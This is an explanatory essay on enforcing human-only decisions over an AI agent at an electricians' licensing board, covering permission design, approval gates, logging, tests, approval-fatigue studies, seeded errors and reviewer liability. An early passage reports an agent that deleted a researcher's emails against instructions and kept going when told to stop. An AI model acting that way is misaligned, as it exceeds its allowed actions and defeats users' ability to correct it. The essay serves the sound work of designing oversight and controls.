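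The agency's answer would depend on how trustworthy the algorithm was and how much discretion the decision required. A trustworthy algorithm could largely take over decisions that needed little discretion, and an untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that needed a lot. In other cases, people would decide alone unless experiments showed that the algorithm improved their decisions. Green wanted agencies to run those experiments first with laypeople and then with the staff who would use the system, and to keep monitoring overrides after adopting the system.

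Institutional approval can fail too. Australia's Cabinet considered Robodebt before it began, but the proposal misdescribed how the scheme would work. Green's plan would also have to account for software that changes after approval, since a test of reviewers with one model is weak evidence of how they will behave with its successor. Even so, he demands evidence, which most review rules do not. The hiring laws of New York, California and Colorado do not require employers to measure whether reviewers make decisions better or worse.

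## Enforcing the prohibition in software and in working practice

An organisation that reserves a decision for people can build its software so that an AI agent cannot make it. Suppose a state board that licenses electricians uses an agent to read each application, check the certificates against the issuing colleges' registers, and draft an assessment. The agent may recommend a refusal but may not record one, because the board's rules leave that to a licensing officer.

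It is safer for the board to withhold a permission than to put the prohibition in the agent's instructions, because withholding it works even if the agent misreads or ignores what it is told. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

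### Withholding the power to refuse

The agent needs its own account, which can read applications and write drafts but cannot write to the decision record, the database table that determines whether someone holds a licence. If the agent used an officer's login, the record might show that the officer refused someone whose file the officer never opened. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, distinguish between authentication, which confirms who is acting; authorisation, which determines what they may do; and auditability, which lets others verify the record. They propose that each agent carry a digital credential identifying the agent, the person it acts for and the limits of its authority.

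The board also needs a policy engine, a program that checks every request against written rules before the system acts on it. GovStack's *The Governance Model*, part of a set of specifications for digital government services, gives the example of a rule that an organisation must keep data for five years. When the rule is written as code, employees don't have to remember it because the system rejects any request to delete the data sooner. GovStack puts welfare grants and visa approvals in its highest risk class, which would also cover a licence refusal and requires software to stop for human review before it commits a decision.

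The engine should deny any request that no rule allows, so that an unforeseen request fails until someone writes a rule for it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a different arrangement for agents in general: the software blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person. That suits a programmer, who can usually judge an unexpected request. At the licensing board, it would send officers requests that nobody had planned for, and an officer in a hurry might approve one.

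The agent must not be able to change the rules either. On the scientific computing platform described in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), coding agents can freely edit files in the user's project but must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because doing so could change their own permissions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) would always have people make any changes to an agent's limits. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes enforcing those limits outside the agent, so that they don't depend on the agent restraining itself.

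### Approval by someone else

Separation of duties means whoever proposes an action may not approve it. Companies use it for large payments, which one employee enters and another releases. The proposer is less obvious when an agent drafts the proposal. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents usually ask their own user for approval, which blurs the line between user and overseer. An officer who has told the agent to clear a backlog by Friday has a reason to approve whatever it produces. The board should therefore treat that officer as a proposer too, and require a different officer to approve the refusal.

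The approval should name the officer and cover the exact text of the decision, including the reasons the applicant will read. Software can check this with a hash, a short code calculated from a text, which changes if anyone alters a single character. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a similar safeguard, in which the system stores a snapshot of the proposed action and, after approval, carries out exactly that action. If someone corrects a date in the refusal letter after the officer has approved it, the hash no longer matches and the officer has to approve the letter again. Repeating the approval is a nuisance, but without this check an officer's name could appear under reasons the officer never read.

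Each approval should also work only once. Some coding tools let users approve a type of action for a whole session. This collapses many decisions into one (*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, 2026). With session-wide approval, an officer at the licensing board could refuse 200 people after reading one file.

In pseudocode, the rule might look like this:

```
by default: deny

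allow record_refusal(case, text) only if
    caller is the decision service
    approval.case == case
    approval.text_hash == hash(text)
    approval.officer is a current licensing officer
    approval.officer did not start the agent's task
    approval.used == false
    approval.expires_at > now

then, as one indivisible step:
    set approval.used = true
    write the refusal, with an expiry date
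    add case, officer, text_hash and time to the log
```

The decision service is the only program with permission to write refusals, and it accepts approvals only from officers' accounts. The last three lines must succeed or fail together. Otherwise two requests arriving at the same moment could use the same approval, or a refusal could take effect without a log entry. The approval expires after a few days because the applicant may send a missing certificate in the meantime.

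The log should be append-only, so that entries can be added but not changed or deleted, and someone outside the licensing team should look after it. It should use the account that took each step to identify who acted, which would have prevented much of the confusion in Michigan's fraud files. It should also keep the agent's draft, the model version, the documents the officer opened, and any attempts the engine denied. Perhaps few organisations keep such logs. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that only 20 per cent logged or audited the agents' actions.

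An automated test can confirm that the forbidden write fails:

```
test "the agent cannot record a refusal":
    before = decision_record(case 417)
    result = as agent_account: record_refusal(case 417, "Refused")
    check result == DENIED
    check decision_record(case 417) == before
    check log contains the denied attempt
```

The test compares the record before and after the agent's attempt because a faulty program can report an error even though it has already made the change. A second test should check that a refusal goes through when an officer properly approves it, since the agent's attempt would also fail if the whole service were broken. The board should run both tests on invented applicants whenever anyone changes the software.

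### A score and an older nightly job

Even if all these controls work, the agent may still be refusing people. Suppose the agent's account can also write a score from 0 to 100 in each applicant's file, to help officers sort their work. Years earlier, when human examiners supplied the scores, a programmer wrote a nightly job that rejects everyone below 60. The agent writes a score of 55 on Tuesday afternoon, and on Wednesday morning the board sends a refusal letter. The agent never wrote to the decision record, and the test above still passes.

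The engineers in this example checked what the agent could do but not what other programs did with its output. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with the same problem in the SCHUFA case, where it treated a credit score as the decision because lenders nearly always followed it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that similarly considers what a coding agent's command would do, even if its wording looks harmless.

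The best fix is to attach the rule to the decision record instead of the agent. If every refusal needs an officer's approval, whichever program submits it, the rule also blocks unapproved refusals from the nightly job. The board must also remove any direct database access that older programs still have.

The engineers should then trace each field the agent can write. They list every program that reads the field, then every program that reads those programs' results, and so on until they reach something that affects an applicant. Luo and Leon-Garcia's design would help, because it describes an application as a graph of agents, tools, data sources and human checkpoints. But the graph shows only the components that somebody put in it, so it may omit a forgotten nightly job. Labelling data also helps. If the software labels the agent's score as machine-written and copies the label to anything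 calculated from it, an average of the score and an exam result will also have the label.

A daily count can catch paths that nobody traced, because every refusal in the decision record should match one used approval. If the agent scores 1,000 applicants in a month and 12 per cent fall below 60, the record will contain 120 refusals without approvals, and the board can look for the cause even if it did not know the job existed.

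The count would miss a scheduled job that moved low scorers to a queue nobody opened, because those applicants would have no licence but would never have been refused. The board should therefore also look for applications that have waited too long and check whether their scores are lower than average. An automated test can cover both problems by writing a score of 55 from the agent's account, running every scheduled job, and checking that the applicant has received no refusal or letter and has kept the same place in the queue.

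### How often people approve agents' requests

These controls ensure that an officer approves each refusal, but the officer may do so without reading it. Programmers have more experience of this problem than licensing officers, because they get permission prompts from coding agents many times a day.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier put the figure at 93 per cent. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But users also avoid being asked, starting a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks turned off.

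Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The company's published totals break down as follows.

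| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check allowed, or about 5 per cent. Human approval of this kind would add little to the automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, however, where they might have taken more care. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

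Programmers' own reports are only slightly more encouraging. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and found that 47.7 per cent believed they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than a settled preference, so software should not treat it as permission to stop asking. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users do so more often.

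Being careful in general does not seem to help much. Among the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others. Developers of safety-critical systems reported approving most types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed, were more careful about several risky types of action. The licensing board could likewise show officers which entries in the record would change and what the applicant would receive.

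Permission requests often don't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the user approved a request that showed a command but not its effect. In 80, the software approved the action automatically, in some cases because users had turned the requests off to avoid answering hundreds of them.

Rules written in advance do not solve the problem if they only postpone the decision. Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which the user had not requested. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This group's rate of blocking unrequested actions was about 20 percentage points lower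 than that of people who were asked to approve each action individually. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

The licensing board should therefore use "never" wherever it already knows the answer. For example, the engine could block any refusal before the applicant's deadline for sending documents has passed, so officers need not check the date. Officers would then see fewer requests and have more to judge in each. Claude Code's users reject only 3 per cent of individual permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans it presents, though some of the rejected plans may have been a matter of taste rather than mistaken. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a plan cannot catch a mistake in a later detail, while someone who sees every action may miss the one that matters among hundreds. A complete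 draft refusal with its supporting documents is a reasonable amount to review in one decision.

### Testing whether officers review

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is present but cannot judge independently. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection they need. Ghanem lists measurements for most of these, many of which the board's software could collect.

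The most useful change is to hide the agent's draft until the officer has read the documents and recorded a provisional decision. The log then shows how often the officer and the agent disagreed, and which of them changed the outcome. Ghanem cites an experiment in which people relied less on a machine when they had to judge for themselves before seeing its answer. As with exam marking, the board saves little time if a person does the whole assessment first. It could use this procedure only when the agent recommends refusal, but it would have to mix in some other cases so that officers couldn't tell what the agent had recommended.

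The software can also record how long a file was open and which documents the officer looked at. These records would supply part of the evidence that Colorado asks employers for. As in hiring, it is easier to use them to detect a token review than to prove that a review was real.

The board can compare each officer's override rate with the agent's measured error rate. Suppose audits have found that 4 per cent of the agent's drafts are wrong. An officer who has handled 500 drafts has probably seen about 20 wrong ones. If the officer changed none of the 500, then in Ghanem's words the officer "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". If the officer changed 20, those may not be the 20 that contained errors, so the board still has to check which changes were correct.

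The licensing board can find this out by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the queue. English exam boards already test their examiners this way. A seeded draft might recommend refusing an invented applicant because of another electrician's disciplinary record. Officers know that the queue contains seeded drafts but not which ones they are, and the system withdraws each one before a letter goes out. Some invented applicants should have correct drafts, so that an officer cannot score well by overturning everything.

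Seeds give an imprecise estimate unless there are many of them. Suppose an officer catches 10 of 20. A standard formula for the uncertainty, the 95 per cent Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where *p* is the share caught, *n* the number of seeds and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 20, the interval runs from about 30 to 70 per cent. The officer may miss most such errors or catch most of them. If the officer catches 100 of 200, the interval narrows to between 43 and 57 per cent. But an officer who decides 40 cases a week, two of them seeds, needs ten weeks to meet 20 seeds and almost two years to meet 200.

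The board should therefore not rank its officers by a few months of results. It can pool the results to judge the whole procedure and can quickly identify an officer who approves everything, because an officer who catches half of such errors has about a one in a million chance of missing all 20.

Officers may also catch planted errors more easily than real ones. Ghanem proposes a ratio that would reveal this:

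ρ = miss rate on the agent's own errors / miss rate on independently seeded errors

If officers miss 20 per cent of the seeds but 50 per cent of the agent's own errors, ρ is 2.5, and the seeds make the review look much better than it is. Ghanem expects the ratio to be higher when people see the machine's answer first, because they adopt its assumptions, but presents this as a hypothesis. To calculate the ratio, the board needs to find errors that the officers missed. It could do this by having a second officer re-decide a random sample of finished cases without seeing the draft or the first decision. The sample should include licences that the board granted, since those applicants will not complain about a mistake in their favour.

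Even if the second officer checks a sample of 60 refusals and finds no errors, up to about 5 per cent of all refusals could still be wrong. When two officers disagree about whether experience abroad is equivalent to an apprenticeship, the cause may be a vague rule rather than an error.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who correct individual outputs, people who watch for patterns and change the system, and people who enforce legal duties. It judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, if a board finds that its officers catch 10 per cent of seeded errors, it should do more than remind them to concentrate. It should reduce their caseload, change what they see, or stop using the agent for refusals until they do better.

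Officers also need to decide some cases without a draft from the agent. *The Institutional Window* (2026) argues that people build the skill to take over from a machine by working through cases rather than by approving them. If officers decide one case in ten on their own, they keep practising, and the board can compare their work with and without the agent.

### Refusals that lapse

Some wrong refusals will still get through, and a refusal often stays in force until someone changes it. Suppose that the board's refusals bar people from applying again and appear on a register that employers can search. If each refusal has an expiry date, both effects end on that date unless an officer renews the refusal. The applicant can then apply again without the old refusal counting against them, but does not automatically receive a licence. Ghanem recommends automatic expiry for a similar purpose in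 computer security, where a program may block a suspicious connection on its own if the block expires automatically.

Expiry limits the harm from errors that nobody discovers. As the Robodebt and Michigan cases showed, the total time that people spend under wrong decisions grows roughly with the square of the delay. If each decision expires after *D* weeks and nobody renews the wrong ones, then for any delay *T* longer than *D* the total is approximately

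H = ne(TD − D²/2)

where *n* is the number of decisions a week and *e* the share that are wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions a week, a fifth of them wrong, expiry after 26 weeks would reduce the total over 100 weeks from a million person-weeks to about 452,000. After the first 26 weeks the total grows steadily instead of accelerating.

The benefit disappears if officers renew refusals as carelessly as they approved them. A renewal should therefore need the same approval as a new refusal, with current evidence and fresh reasons. The agent should have no permission to renew a refusal, and the officer who made the original decision should not renew it either.

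Expiry is riskier when a decision protects other people. If the board has banned an electrician whose wiring caused a fire, the ban should not end just because the office was short of staff. The board could give such bans longer terms, warn a named manager well before they expire, and allow one short extension while an officer reviews the case. A refusal because of a missing document can safely expire within months.

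### Classifying what the person can change

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify these arrangements by what the person can change. They use the oracle machine from the theory of computation, which is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. Here the source is a person. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results, and the power to stop the program does not count.

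| Type | What the person can do | Equivalent in computation theory |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the program finish or stop it | A total function: the input alone fixes the result |
| Endpoint action | Answer one real query, and the answer is the result | A many-one reduction |
| Involved interaction | Answer several real queries, perhaps without a fixed limit, while the program works | A Turing reduction |

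By this classification, the board's approval gate may be only trivial monitoring. If the officer can only approve or block a refusal, the software never produces any result except the one the agent proposed. Blocking the refusal does not help the applicant much, because they still have no licence. To make the gate an endpoint action, the board must also let the officer grant the licence or ask for more evidence. The gate becomes an involved interaction if the officer can send the agent to check a reference, read the answer and then ask about something else.

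Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the most potential for safety, and argue that European law should expect more than a single choice at the end. They also show why involved interaction is hard to prove. A program that asks 20 yes-or-no questions could appear to involve the person deeply, but answering them is mathematically equivalent to making a single choice from a list of 1,048,576 combinations. Some of the questions may be pointless, or the program may ignore the answers. The board can test for ignored answers by giving its software opposite answers in otherwise identical cases and checking whether the result changes, but this test can't show whether an officer has thought about the answer.

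An arrangement can also change from one type to another without anyone changing the software. Chiodo and colleagues describe the SCHUFA case as an example, since the bank's employees still had a choice at the end. They think more questions along the way could have prevented the change. That seems optimistic, since an employee who follows a score out of habit may answer the questions with just as little thought.

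Chiodo and colleagues also describe what they call an unavoidable trade-off between explanation and responsibility. If an officer and an agent exchange ten questions, the log shows more about how they reached the result, but it becomes harder to tell whose contribution caused a mistake. The board can still decide in advance who must answer for the result, by requiring one officer to approve the final text and accepting liability itself.

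Without such a rule, the blame may fall on the person with the least control. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in the United States. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but warned the operator only 0.2 seconds before it. The operator, who was looking down, could do little more than brake or take the wheel, which Chiodo and colleagues class as trivial monitoring. They report that the operator bore criminal and civil liability.

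### Why the ability to override is hard to see

The classification describes what an officer could change, but an officer who is free to make any change may no longer be able to recognise a bad draft. Bauer doubts that regulators can check this ability and argues that nobody can see it in the finished work either. When the AI is right, a skilled reviewer and one who reviews in name only produce the same result, so their results differ less often as the AI improves.

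In Bauer's model, a promise to pay for failures could distinguish careful reviewers from nominal ones. Suppose that the licensing board hires a contractor to review the agent's drafts, and that the agent is wrong in 2 per cent of cases. A careful contractor catches 80 per cent of the errors, so 0.4 per cent of its cases fail. A nominal one catches 10 per cent, so 1.8 per cent fail. If the board can prove 85 per cent of failures, a promise to pay $60,000 for each proven failure would cost the careful contractor an average of $204 a case and the nominal one $918. If the board pays an extra $500 a case for the promise, only the careful contractor can make it without losing money, so the board can identify the careful contractor even though the finished work doesn't show which one it is.

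The promised payment must be large enough to compensate for failures that the board never proves. If a failure costs the board *v* and the board can prove a share *θ* of failures, the payment must be at least *v*/*θ*. For a loss of $50,000 and *θ* = 0.85, that is about $58,800. If the board investigates failures with software built on the same AI model as the agent, the software may make the same mistakes as the agent, which would lower *θ*. At *θ* = 0.51, the payment must be about $98,000, nearly twice the loss. The contractor must also be able to pay that much, and a court must be willing to enforce the promise.

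Courts are often reluctant to enforce payments above the actual loss. Since a 2015 decision by the UK Supreme Court, English courts may do so if the payment is in proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that a court would recognise skilled human review as such an interest only if these promises actually distinguished skilled reviewers from nominal ones. But they can do that only if people expect courts to enforce more than the loss. The model expresses this circle as

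m′ = 1 + λF(m)

where *m* is the multiple of the actual loss that people now expect courts to enforce, and *m′* is the multiple they expect next. *F*(*m*) is the share of cases in which a promise of that size would work, and *λ* is the most that courts would add beyond the loss. If people expect only compensation, *m* is 1, no promise works, *F* is zero and *m* stays at 1. With Bauer's figures for England, where *λ* is 3, expectations that start above 1.77 rise to 4, and those that start below it fall back to 1. An arrangement that would reveal good reviewers can therefore fail to develop simply because nobody expects courts to support it.

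Bauer's proof of the model's core was checked by computer, but the figures come from legal sources and assumptions rather than estimates from contracts. Bauer also knows of no court that has recognised this interest. The model fits a contractor better than a public board, because an electrician cannot switch to another board that promises more.

A board that hires a contractor can also plant errors in the contractor's queue, which shows some of the contractor's reviewing ability without waiting for a court. Planted errors test only the kinds of error the board thought of, whereas a promise to pay covers the others too. But a contractor's refusal to make that promise doesn't prove that it reviews poorly. Insurers began to exclude losses from generative AI in January 2026, and a careful contractor without insurance may be unable to risk $98,000 on each case.
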